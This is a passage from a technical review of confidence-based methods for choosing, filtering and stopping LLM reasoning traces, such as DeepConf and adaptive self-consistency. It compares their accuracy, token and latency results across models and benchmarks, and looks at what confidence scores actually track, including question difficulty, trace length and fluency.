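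No intermediate retention rate works for every model. With the lowest-group score, DeepSeek-8B's best accuracy on HMMT 2025 rose from 69.9% to 79.0% as the share of traces kept shrank from 90% to 10%. Qwen3-8B's best accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 82.7% to 77.9% with the same change. For Qwen3-32B on HMMT 2025, keeping 25% of traces gave the best result, 67.3%, compared with 63.4% for the majority vote and 64.4% for keeping the top 10%. Someone without labelled answers for a new set of problems has no obvious way to tell which pattern to expect.

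The filter also adds much less than voting itself. On these 20 settings, plain majority voting beat a single trace by about 10.4 points on average, and the top-10% filter added another 1.2 points.

### What 30 problems can show

Each of the four contests has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. GPT-OSS-120B's gain on AIME 2025 is less than one problem, and its loss on HMMT 2025 is slightly more than one. Qwen3-8B's loss on AIME 2025 is about two problems. Even DeepSeek-8B's 14.3-point gain on HMMT 2025 is about four problems.

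Averaging over 64 draws evens out the luck of which 512 traces a run used, so the results measure quite precisely how each rule does on these problems with these models. But every draw uses the same 30 problems and the same pool of traces, so the results don't show how each rule would do on another contest.

A sign test shows roughly how much evidence is needed. If filtering were no better than plain voting, each problem on which the two differ would be equally likely to favor either one. Even if all of these problems favored the same method, there would have to be at least six for the result to have less than a 5% chance of arising by luck (2 × ½⁶ is about 3%). A net gain of four problems falls short of that if it comes from a handful of problems switching from wrong to right.

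Combining the 23 pairs helps, but less than it would if they were independent, because the five models answered the same questions and DeepSeek-8B is derived from Qwen3-8B. If the pairs were independent, a split at least as uneven as 16 rises to six falls would arise by chance about 5% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 12 to eight, the result for the lowest-group score, would arise about half the time. The count also depends on the comparison. With the vote size fixed at 512, the same filter helped in 14 of the 20 settings.

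Another reason for caution is that Fu and colleagues tabulate 25 rules besides majority voting. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, where the plain vote scored 80.1%, their top-10% filters ranged from 77.4% to 86.6% depending on the confidence score used. Reporting only the best of these would overstate what to expect on new problems. The average gain doesn't depend on picking the best filter, though. Eight of the nine top-10% filters averaged above 83.0%, and the exception used only the first tenth of each trace. The evidence supports a modest average benefit from filtering on this group of models and problems, but it isn't enough to predict which models or problems will benefit.

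### Independent tests of weighting

The largest independent test confirms that weighting makes little difference. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight traces for each of 1,171 problems from eight models in the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 families. (Two of the eight were Qwen3 models already in the set, run with the reasoning mode switched off.) The problems came from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The paper compared seven weighting methods with plain voting on every model and benchmark, making 280 comparisons. Six of the methods used a single signal, such as token entropy, log-probability or length, and the seventh combined all six.

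None of the 280 beat the plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The average improvement was 0.61 points on the benchmark with 90 problems and 0.15 on the one with 500. Althoubi interprets this as an apparent effect that shrinks when the test is more sensitive, although the benchmarks also differ in difficulty.

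Selection rules have less room to improve on a plain majority vote when the model is better. If most of the traces are right, the plain vote is right too, so a different rule can help only on the remaining problems. Althoubi compared the same Qwen3 models with and without their reasoning mode. Fewer than half of the traces were correct on an average of 36.9% of problems without reasoning mode and 13.6% with it. These figures include problems on which no trace was correct. The study is a limited test of confidence voting in general because it used only eight traces per problem and didn't test filtering.

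The pattern in Kang and colleagues' results also appears when models state their own confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trains models to express confidence in words or numbers instead of computing it from token probabilities. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, with 16 samples per question, the most confident sample was correct 77.75% of the time, the majority answer 78.59%, and the confidence-weighted answer 79.05%. At least one sample was correct on 87.19% of the questions, so weighting achieved about a twentieth of the improvement over the majority vote that a perfect selector could have achieved.

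Training can make weighting votes by confidence more useful. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a model trained with ordinary GRPO to one whose reward also encouraged a gap in confidence between correct and incorrect reasoning. Their pass@1 was nearly identical, but the second model gained consistently more from confidence-weighted voting. The confidence came from a separate probe at each reasoning step, so the result doesn't show that token probabilities would work equally well.

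### Independent tests of filtering and rival rules

Filtering has had fewer outside tests, and the results depend heavily on the set-up. Li and colleagues applied DeepConf and Borda voting to Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, with up to eight traces per question. On GSM8K with eight traces they found:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain vote, temperature 1 | 31.61 |
| Most self-certain trace | 28.73 |
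| Borda vote, best exponent | 32.22 |
| DeepConf, best of 30 variants | 33.36 |
| Plain vote, temperature 0.6 | 41.32 |

The best DeepConf variant weighted all eight votes without filtering any. All 24 filtering variants did worse than the plain vote, scoring between 19.71% and 26.61%. The top 10% or 25% of eight traces is only one or two traces, which makes filtering close to best-of-N, so this isn't a fair test of DeepConf as Fu and colleagues designed it. It does show that filtering needs a large pool. The gains from confidence were also small compared with those from simply lowering the sampling temperature to 0.6, which added almost ten points to the plain vote.

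On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the same small model scored 16.24% with a plain majority vote over eight traces, 16.76% with the best DeepConf variant and 14.68% with the best Borda exponent. These scores are not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, so the model's confidence was of little use to any rule.

Confidence voting has also done little for agents that operate websites. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), the best DeepConf variant scored 43.8% on WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks, compared with 43.2% for majority voting. According to the paper, DeepConf is also hard to use in practice because it needs token log-probabilities that many commercial services don't provide. The main tests of DeepConf and self-certainty described here all used models with public weights, so they provide little evidence about the strongest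 commercial models.

*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports a more favorable result for filtering. It argues that a trace's average confidence matters less than how its confidence changes along the way, and it weights votes by a measure of that change. Averaged over the models and datasets tested, this rule beat majority voting by 5.4%, DeepConf with the whole-trace mean by 4.8%, and DeepConf's top-10% tail filter by 1.7%. By subtraction, the tail filter beat majority voting by about 3.7%, while the whole-trace mean beat it by only 0.6%. That agrees with Fu and colleagues' finding that filtering helps much more than weighting. The researchers were promoting a rival method, so they had no reason to overstate DeepConf's gains.

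*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) splits each trace's vote according to its confidence. A share equal to the confidence goes to the trace's own answer, and the rest is divided among other traces with similar reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, one version of this rule raised accuracy from 40.71% to 42.21%. The rule changes nothing on questions where at least 12 of the 16 traces agree, so the whole gain comes from questions with less agreement.

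## How can confidence cut a trace short or steer it while it is being written?

Confidence filtering generates every trace in full and then discards most of them. But a program can act sooner, because it can compute confidence while the model is still writing. It can abandon a trace whose confidence has dropped too low, stop sampling once the answers agree, or choose the most confident of several possible next steps.

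### Online DeepConf

The online version of DeepConf, by Fu and colleagues, abandons weak traces and also stops sampling early. For each question it works as follows:

1. Generate 16 complete warm-up traces and compute the lowest group confidence of each, using 2,048-token windows.
2. Set a threshold from these 16 scores. The aggressive setting puts it at the 90th percentile, so that about 10% of the warm-up traces pass. The conservative setting puts it at the 10th percentile, so that about 90% pass.
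3. Start a new trace and track its average confidence over the latest 2,048 tokens. If the average falls below the threshold, stop the trace and discard it.
4. Add each finished trace to a confidence-weighted vote. If the leading answer holds at least 95% of the total weight, return it. Otherwise go back to step 3 until the budget, typically 512 traces, runs out.

Lowest group confidence suits step 3 because it never rises as a trace grows. *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) states this property for its own version of the rule. Once a window drops below the threshold, the trace's score stays below it, so stopping early discards only traces that a filter with the same threshold would have rejected.

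Fu and colleagues compared both settings with a plain vote over 512 traces, on the same 23 pairs of model and benchmark as in their offline tests. This table gives the range across benchmarks for each model:

| Model | Tokens saved, aggressive | Accuracy change, aggressive (points) | Tokens saved, conservative | Accuracy change, conservative (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 64–78% | −0.8 to +7.8 | 24–59% | −0.9 to +0.2 |
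| Qwen3-8B | 46–61% | −4.4 to +6.5 | 17–43% | 0.0 to +0.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44–67% | −0.9 to +4.7 | 19–56% | 0.0 to +1.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73–81% | −1.0 to +0.7 | 26–49% | −0.1 to +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73–85% | −0.8 to +0.8 | 32–56% | −0.1 to +0.2 |

The aggressive setting raised accuracy in 15 pairs, lowered it in seven and left it unchanged in one, for an average gain of 1.3 points. As with the offline filter, the largest gain was DeepSeek-8B's on HMMT 2025 and the largest loss was Qwen3-8B's on AIME 2025.

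### Where the savings come from

Abandoning weak traces and halting on agreement are separate mechanisms, and Fu and colleagues measured them separately for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024:

| Method | Aggressive (millions of tokens) | Conservative (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote over 512 traces | 200 | 200 |
| Abandoning weak traces only | 140 | 194 |
| Abandoning weak traces and halting at 95% | 66 | 88 |

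In the conservative setting, abandoning weak traces saves 6 million tokens, and halting based on agreement among the answers saves another 106 million, about 95% of the saving. The split is more even in the aggressive setting, with 60 million saved by abandoning traces and 74 million by halting.

The aggressive threshold rejects about nine traces in ten but by itself saves only 30% of the tokens, because it rejects them late. If the rejected traces would have been about as long as the others, they must run for roughly two-thirds of their length, on average, before a window's confidence falls below the threshold. Rejection comes sooner with DeepSeek-8B, for which abandoning weak traces saved 52% to 57% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark.

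The halting rule saves fewer tokens on harder problems, because the answers rarely reach 95% agreement. For Qwen3-32B on HMMT 2025, it reduced the aggressive setting's total only from 190 million tokens to 155 million. It also saves less when the budget is small. On AIME 2024, it cut the aggressive total by 15% with a budget of 32 traces, compared with 53% for 512, because the 16 warm-up traces are half of the smaller budget. The 95% rule did not change accuracy on AIME 2024. Lowering the required agreement to 85% saved more tokens but reduced the aggressive setting's accuracy by 0.3 points.

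### Halting on agreement alone

Older methods stop sampling when answers agree, which a program can check without token probabilities. Adaptive-Consistency (2023) samples traces one at a time and checks after each whether it can stop. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency (2024) samples them in small batches and stops when the answers within a batch agree. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) uses both as baselines alongside online DeepConf.

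Adaptive-Consistency treats the leading answer's true share of the vote as unknown. If there are only two competing answers, with a votes for the leader and b for its rival, the share has a Beta(a + 1, b + 1) distribution, and sampling stops once the probability that the share exceeds one half passes a set threshold. With a 95% threshold, four traces that all agree are enough, because the probability is 1 − ½⁵, or about 97%. If one trace gives the other answer, the leader needs six votes.

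DeepConf's halting rule is stricter than Adaptive-Consistency's. DeepConf stops only when the leading answer holds 95% of the vote, whereas Adaptive-Consistency stops once that answer is very likely to win. If 70% of the voting traces favour one answer, DeepConf will usually use its whole budget, while Adaptive-Consistency could stop at 12 votes to 5.

Two comparisons suggest that stopping on agreement uses fewer tokens, while using confidence adds some accuracy. *Dual-Dimensional Consistency* (2026) tested both methods with a budget of 512 traces on five models and five benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, Adaptive-Consistency used fewer tokens than conservative DeepConf on every model, and fewer than aggressive DeepConf on four of the five. Aggressive DeepConf was 1.7 to 5.7 points more accurate. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods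 with 32 traces on three models and three benchmarks. Adaptive-Consistency used fewer tokens in eight of the nine cases, and DeepConf's weighted vote was more accurate in seven. DeepConf's two largest leads, of about 14 points each, came with Phi-4-reasoning-plus. In one of them, on GPQA-Diamond, Adaptive-Consistency scored nine points below a vote over all 32 traces, a surprisingly large loss for a rule that only ends the vote early.

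*Dual-Dimensional Consistency* also proposes its own rule, which uses the Beta test but counts each trace's confidence score instead of a single vote. It used about a third of Adaptive-Consistency's tokens on average and was more accurate on all five models. Some of the token reduction may come from the scale of the scores. If they are raw top-k averages of around 15, each trace counts as 15 votes, and a 9–7 split among the first 16 traces gives a 97% probability that the leading answer has a true majority, compared with 69% at one vote per trace. In the paper's ablation, going back to one vote per trace quadrupled Qwen3-4B's token use on AIME 2025, which fits this explanation.

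### What early termination can lose

A threshold based on 16 scores is a rough estimate, especially in the aggressive setting, where it depends on the two or three most confident warm-up traces. If the threshold equals the second-highest score, 12% of new traces will pass on average, but one time in ten the true pass rate will be below 2% or above 26%. Over the 496 traces left in the budget, those two rates would give about 11 votes and about 130 votes.

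This seems to matter little on average. Fu and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 32 warm-up traces on 15 pairs of model and benchmark, and accuracy was mostly within a point of the offline filter's. The largest gap was for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025, where the online version was 2.2 points less accurate with 8 warm-up traces and 0.8 points less accurate with 32. These figures are averages over 64 runs, though, and a user who asks a question once gets a single threshold.

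The other danger is that a trace with low confidence midway may still reach a correct answer, because some uncertainty is normal in good traces. Bin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore Briefly, Then Decide*, tracked the running average of token entropy in correct answers to GSM8K problems. This average rose at the start in all four set-ups, and it kept rising for Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, found that confidence drops sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovers over about 50 tokens, following the same pattern in correct and incorrect traces.

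Averaging over a 2,048-token window smooths out a brief dip in confidence, but a long doubtful stretch will end a trace even if the model would have found the right answer afterward. Long traces are also more likely to be cut short, because they contain more windows. In Mallappa's data, the lowest group confidence of a typical long MATH trace fell by 0.74 as the trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens.

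*Dual-Dimensional Consistency* tries to keep traces whose confidence recovers after a dip. It drops the traces with the lowest confidence, keeps those with the highest, and judges the rest by the direction of their recent scores. Among these, it keeps traces whose confidence is rising again and is more likely to drop those whose confidence is erratic or steadily falling. Replacing this rule with a fixed cutoff lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 82.1% to 75.3%, or about two problems. In the three other tests of the same change, accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points, so the evidence for the rule comes largely from one result.

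Early termination also has to beat simply sampling fewer traces. Mallappa simulated this comparison with 16 stored traces per problem from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 200 MATH problems, with half the compute of the full vote, sampling fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy and the best confidence-based stopping rule gave 88.4%. On 300 GSM8K problems, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other. This is a limited test of DeepConf, since 44% of the answered MATH traces and 75% of the answered GSM8K traces were shorter than one 2,048-token window.

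Fu and colleagues' own results are more favourable but mixed. They looked for the fewest tokens needed to match the accuracy of plain voting on the four mathematics contests, with budgets from 32 to 512 traces. The aggressive setting typically needed 19% to 96% fewer tokens than plain voting, but in eight of the 20 pairs of model and contest it never reached the same accuracy with fewer tokens.

### Stopping because the model is sure

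High confidence can also be a reason to stop a trace, when the model has already settled on an answer and further reasoning would be wasted. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports that correct traces tend to reach a high, stable level of confidence early, while incorrect ones run longer and keep fluctuating. This suggests stopping a trace once its confidence has levelled off.

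A model can be highly confident in a wrong answer partway through a trace, so a single high score is not a safe reason to stop. In an example from *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026), a program extracts a provisional answer after every reasoning step. The model's first two answers are 1 and 1997, and its third is 998, with a confidence of 0.91. All three are wrong, but a rule that stops at the first high score would probably return 998. The paper's method waits until the same answer has recurred over several steps and the confidence has also been consistent.

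### Do fewer tokens mean less waiting?

Fu and colleagues drew their online traces from a stored pool and counted tokens, so their results don't show how much time a user would save. Token and time savings can differ a great deal because a server can generate many traces at once, whereas a halting rule saves the most tokens when traces run one after another. *CGES* (2025), which uses confidence to decide when to stop sampling, cut the number of traces per question from 16 to about seven and the time per question by 40% to 50%. It measured this at a batch size of 1, so plain voting probably couldn't save time by running its traces in parallel.

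Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, timed aggressive DeepConf against plain voting with 64 traces per question on a single GPU. They tested three models on five groups of benchmarks, which gave 15 cases. DeepConf used fewer tokens in every case. It was 31% to 42% faster on contest mathematics, but it was slower in six cases, all in science, code or logic. With Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GPQA-Diamond, it used 47% fewer tokens but took 19% longer. Accuracy rose in seven cases and fell in eight, with an average change of +0.3 points, so the gain that Fu and colleagues measured with 512 traces almost disappeared with 64.

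The timings for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025 help explain these results. The server stores intermediate results for every token of each unfinished trace, so long traces soon fill the GPU's memory, and some must wait until others finish. Under plain voting, a trace spent an average of 1,526 seconds waiting and 1,256 seconds generating. DeepConf cut the waiting to 263 seconds, but generation rose to 1,406 seconds, even though there were far fewer tokens. The program must finish the 16 warm-up traces before starting the other 48, and each stage lasts about as long as its slowest traces. With short answers, memory is less likely to fill up, so there is little waiting to remove, and the extra stage can make DeepConf slower overall.

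Other measurements also show that token savings and time savings need to be tested separately. *CoRefine* (2026) compared DeepConf with plain voting on AIME 2024, using 20 traces each. DeepConf reduced the total time from 11.85 hours to 7.19, while accuracy went from 90.6% to 91.3%. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) timed several methods that end a single trace early. Its own method was 1.15 to 1.40 times as fast as letting the model finish. Another method, DEER, shortened the reasoning but ran at only 0.52 to 0.71 times the speed of letting the model finish, because such methods add work, such as asking for trial answers along the way.

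Liang and colleagues' successor to DeepConf discards a trace only when the GPU's memory is full, and it discards the one with the lowest score. A small network computes the scores from the language model's internal activations. The method was faster than DeepConf in all 15 cases, although it used more tokens in 13 of them. The language model's weights stay fixed, but the scoring network must be trained on 10,000 traces marked right or wrong.

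### Choosing the next step by confidence

All of these methods leave the content of each trace to random sampling. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (Legrand, Kardos and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence to steer a single trace. At each reasoning step, the method samples two, four or eight candidate continuations, each ending at a double line break or after 300 tokens. It computes the average self-certainty of each candidate, using Kang and colleagues' formula, and adds the highest-scoring one to the trace. It repeats this until the model gives an answer or reaches 40 steps. Because the method produces only one answer, it also works for open-ended questions on which a vote is impossible.

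The tests used small models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion. On 500 MATH problems, choosing steps by self-certainty generally did better than greedy decoding, even with two candidates per step. In several cases it matched or beat a majority vote over the same number of traces, but voting is a weak baseline with so few traces, since two traces can only agree or tie. On 100 GSM8K problems translated into Danish, one Qwen model was up to four times as accurate with this method as with greedy decoding.

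The most informative experiment varied the number of steps chosen by confidence. On 100 MATH problems with Qwen2.5-3B, the program chose among 16 sampled candidates at each step for a set number of steps, then let the model finish normally. Accuracy was highest when selection covered only the first one to five steps, and it fell when selection continued through the whole trace. Legrand and colleagues suggest that the early steps fix the plan of a solution, and that repeatedly choosing for confidence leads to brittle or degenerate reasoning. With only 100 problems, the standard error of each accuracy figure can be as large as five percentage points, so the best number of steps is uncertain.

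Early selection also generates fewer tokens. If a solution has ten steps of equal length, sampling 16 candidates at each of the first three steps and one at each of the other seven produces 55 steps, or as many tokens as 5.5 full traces. Sampling 16 candidates at every step would produce as many tokens as 16 full traces.

Fork-think, a method from Al-Khalili and colleagues, combines steering with voting. The model writes the first 2,048 tokens greedily. Fork-think then uses confidence to pick one position in that text, samples 32 continuations from there, and takes a majority vote. Across nine pairs of model and benchmark, it used 3% to 30% fewer tokens than 32 independent traces, and accuracy changed by −4.8 to +4.0 points. On AIME 2025 it took 38% to 57% less time.

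Al-Khalili and colleagues say Fork-think branches at the token where the model is least confident, but their formula appears to select the token where it is most confident. The formula averages the log-probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, without the minus sign in DeepConf's score, and takes the position with the lowest average, which is where the distribution is most peaked. In their ablation, branching at the highest average used about as many tokens as branching at the highest entropy, as expected if both rules find uncertain positions. Branching at the highest average also saved fewer tokens than the rule they adopted in five of six tests. Fork-think's savings are therefore poor evidence that a model should branch where it is unsure.

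## What do token-level confidence scores track?

A trace may score high because it is correct, but also because its question is easy, because it is short or because its text is easy to predict. Researchers often merge three claims about what a high score means:

- Traces for easier questions score higher.
- Among traces for the same question, the correct ones score higher.
- The score equals the probability that the trace is correct.

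Selection depends only on the second claim, because it compares traces of one question with each other.

### Calibration is a different property

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that 80% of the traces scoring 0.8 are correct. A perfectly calibrated score can still be useless for selection. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a thought experiment in which a model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A score of 0.95 for every easy trace and 0.05 for every hard trace is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish between two answers to the same question.

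They found a similar pattern in real scores from nine instruction-tuned models on four benchmarks. For each score, the table gives the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after rescaling), how often a correct trace scored higher than an incorrect one for the same question, and how many fewer traces a weighted vote over 10 traces needed than an equally accurate plain vote.

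| Confidence score | Calibration error | Correct trace scores higher | Traces saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rates its answer 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model rates its answer from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Length-normalised trace probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of the token "1" in a 0-or-1 rating | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

Of the four scores, the best-calibrated was the least useful for voting. The length-normalised probability, the only score computed from the trace's own tokens, had the worst calibration but was the second most useful for selection. Wang and colleagues found no gain from weighting votes by this probability. The difference may be that Taubenfeld and colleagues pass it through a softmax with a tuned temperature, which can make the weights much more unequal.

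### How pooled results can mislead

Fu and colleagues support their use of confidence with a plot that combines traces from all 30 problems of HMMT 2025. Correct traces tend to have higher confidence. But the plot would look much the same if confidence tracked only problem difficulty, because easy problems supply most of the correct traces and hard problems supply most of the incorrect ones.

The AUROC is a standard measure of how well a score separates correct traces from incorrect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right nine times and the second right once, and every trace scores 1 on the first question and 0 on the second. The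 AUROC is 0.9 when the traces are pooled but 0.5 within each question.

They then measured the real difference, using 512 traces for each of 258 questions from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. The table shows results for the logit gap averaged over the whole trace. The middle column gives the chance that, for any two questions, the one the model answers correctly more often has the higher average score.

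| Model | Same-question AUROC | Ranking of questions | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.764 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.568 | 0.732 | 0.763 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.668 | 0.684 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.740 | 0.799 |

The pooled figures look strong because 99% of all pairs of a correct and an incorrect trace come from different questions. When both traces answer the same question, the correct one scores higher about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For GPT-OSS-20B the score is barely better than chance, which fits DeepConf's failure to improve that model's votes. The top-k score does as well as the logit gap, at 61.5%. Entropy averages only 53.2% and is at chance on both Qwen3 models.

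The gap between the first two columns arises partly because the comparisons use different sets of questions. Questions that a model always or never gets right count toward the ranking of questions, but they have no pairs of correct and incorrect traces to compare. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with both correct and incorrect traces, the average in the middle column fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and its lead over the same-question figure was no longer statistically clear. Even so, confidence is at best a modest guide to which trace is right.

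*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the pattern of uncertainty in a trace predict correctness on GSM8K with an AUROC of up to 0.801 by the 300th token. Differences in question difficulty alone could produce an AUROC that high, so the result supports using the classifiers to select traces only if it also holds among traces of the same question.

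### What the difficulty signal is good for

A score that ranks questions can still help decide how many traces each one needs. Zhou and colleagues generate traces for a question until 32 of them have an average logit gap above a threshold over their first 1,000 tokens, or until there are 256 traces in total. They set each model's threshold using a separate contest. A smaller share of traces passes the threshold on hard questions, so those questions get more traces.

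This method used 17.6% of the tokens needed for a plain vote over 256 traces per question, and accuracy fell from 78.71% to 78.44%. Most of the saving comes from the target of 32 traces, because a fixed vote over 32 traces would use about 12.5% of the tokens. Weighting each vote by the rank of the trace's confidence over its last 500 tokens then raised accuracy to 79.54%. This weighting improved accuracy for all of the five models except the larger Gemma model.

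### Where in a trace the signal lies

The choice of the last 500 tokens follows from a comparison of different parts of the same traces, again using the logit gap:

| Part of the trace | Same-question AUROC | Ranking of questions |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 tokens | 0.500 | 0.723 |
| Last 1,000 tokens | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| Whole trace | 0.615 | 0.740 |

Confidence at the start of a trace reflects how hard the question is but doesn't indicate whether the attempt will succeed. Confidence near the end predicts success better, and the final 5% of the trace did best, at 0.651. The ending's advantage over the whole trace is small and uneven. It appeared in nine of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and for Gemma 4-26B the whole trace did better on average.

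DeepConf's results also show that confidence late in a trace is a better filter than confidence early in it. When Fu and colleagues kept the top 10% of traces by confidence over the first tenth of each trace, average accuracy fell from 83.0% to 81.9%, with losses in 15 of the 23 model-benchmark pairs. Using the last tenth instead raised it to 84.6%. Even a random filter would probably lower accuracy a little by cutting the vote from 512 traces to 51, so the fall doesn't mean that traces with high early confidence are more likely to be wrong.

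These findings seem to conflict with Legrand and colleagues' experiment, which got the best results when confidence was used to choose only the first one to five steps. But their small models wrote much shorter solutions, so five steps may have covered a large part of the reasoning.

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, looked for the tokens whose entropy best predicts accuracy, in order to choose a training signal. On three datasets, the correlation was strongest for the last few tokens of the response, much weaker for the first part, and also low for the tokens of the final answer. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that answer tokens gave the best same-question AUROC on four of five models, although they were worse than the rest of the response for ranking questions. The results would agree if the correlation Prabhudesai and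 colleagues found mostly reflects differences between questions, but they don't specify whether they compared traces for the same question.

The signal can't come only from the final answer. Removing the answer from the last 1,000 tokens barely changed the same-question AUROC, from 0.626 to 0.628.

### Trace length

Shorter traces are more often correct, at least for some reasoning models. Fu and colleagues and Mallappa both cite Hassid and colleagues (2025), who showed that preferring short traces can improve accuracy. A confidence score that falls as traces get longer would therefore favor correct traces even if it contained no information beyond trace length.

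Mallappa compared trace length with confidence as ways to rank 16 traces per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using only problems with both correct and incorrect answers. On MATH, ranking traces from shortest to longest gave a same-question AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.585 for DeepConf's lowest group confidence. On GSM8K the two were about equal, at 0.636 and 0.625. Mallappa then subtracted the part of the confidence score that the logarithm of length predicts. The remainder was at chance on both benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.486 and 0.520. The whole-trace mean also fell to chance after the same adjustment.

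The lowest group score tends to fall as a trace gets longer, partly because a longer trace has more windows from which to take the minimum. Confidence drifts slowly, so averaging over 2,048 tokens doesn't smooth out the variation, as it mostly would if confidence varied independently from token to token. When Mallappa shuffled the confidence values within long MATH traces, the lowest group score fell by 0.15 as the traces grew, compared with 0.74 before shuffling.

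The study has two limitations besides its small model. Only 31 MATH problems had mixed answers, so the 95% interval for the length-adjusted AUROC runs from 0.372 to 0.607. Adjusting for length may also remove real information. If confusion makes a trace both longer and less confident, the adjustment removes some of the evidence of confusion from the confidence score. The practical objection to confidence still applies in that case, because length takes no extra compute to measure and needs no token probabilities.

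It isn't clear that length explains the results for larger models. Zhou and colleagues found a signal in the last 1,000 tokens, and a fixed-size window doesn't give long traces extra chances to score low. Confidence could still be lower at the end of long traces than at the end of short ones, so this only partly controls for length. The direction of the length bias also varies. Kang and colleagues found that most scores were higher for longer responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning traces.

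### Hesitation words, digits and formatting

Confidence drops around words such as "Wait" in both correct and incorrect traces, so a single hesitation is not a sign of error. But Mallappa found that incorrect traces contain more of these words than correct ones (6.7 versus 5.8 per thousand tokens on MATH, and 7.7 versus 6.9 on GSM8K). A confidence score could reflect this difference in word frequency without containing any information about the mathematics.

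A trace's average confidence also depends on the kinds of tokens it contains. Zhou and colleagues sorted tokens by their characters and found an average logit gap of 14.6 for word-like tokens, 18.5 for punctuation and formatting, 19.6 for mathematical symbols and 23.1 for digits. If one trace has ten percentage points more digits than another and ten fewer word-like tokens, its average gap is about 0.8 higher, whether or not its arithmetic is right. Copied text also raises the average because it is easy to predict.

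To see how much the mix of tokens distorts selection, they gave the four kinds of token equal weight in every trace. The same-question AUROC rose by 0.009 to 0.023 on four of the five models and fell by 0.007 on the fifth. Equal weighting should have destroyed the signal if it came from the mix, so the mix seems instead to add a little noise.

Formatting can also affect accuracy, because a grader may reject a correct answer in the wrong format. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained some models to be confident and others only to use the required format. Training for confidence gave higher accuracy in 25 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, so formatting doesn't explain the whole effect of that training.

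### Fluency and familiarity

A trace can be easy to predict, sentence by sentence, even if its steps don't follow from one another. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested whether confidence depends on the connections between steps. They sampled 10 traces per question from three models and disrupted the scoring in several ways before picking the most confident trace. They hid earlier steps from the model while it scored each step, hid the question as well, or scored the traces with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model too small to follow much of the reasoning. The traces themselves did not change. These are average accuracies over five benchmarks:

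| Scoring method | Qwen3-8B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Phi-3.5-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 51.8 | 32.0 | 32.4 |
| Earlier steps hidden | 50.0 | 29.7 | 32.1 |
| Earlier steps and question hidden | 49.4 | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Scored by the 0.5B model | 46.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |

Kim and Kim conclude that confidence mainly captures local fluency and how typical the text is. The small average losses suggest that much of the score doesn't depend on the logic connecting the steps. An important exception is GPQA-Diamond, a hard test on which the score from Qwen3-8B, a capable model, apparently did depend on the reasoning. Accuracy there fell from 52.0% to 45.5% with earlier steps hidden, to 44.4% with the steps in random order, and to 32.8% with the small scorer.

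Several results also make the averages hard to interpret. Phi-3.5-mini scored 21.7% on GPQA-Diamond with normal scoring, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so disruption had little accuracy left to reduce. Qwen3-8B scored 95.6% on MATH-500 but only 36.4% on GSM8K, which is much easier, so a problem with extracting the answers may have lowered the GSM8K scores. The effect sizes are also uncertain because the paper's text reports a 3.9-point loss for the small scorer on GPQA-Diamond, while its table shows 19.2 points.

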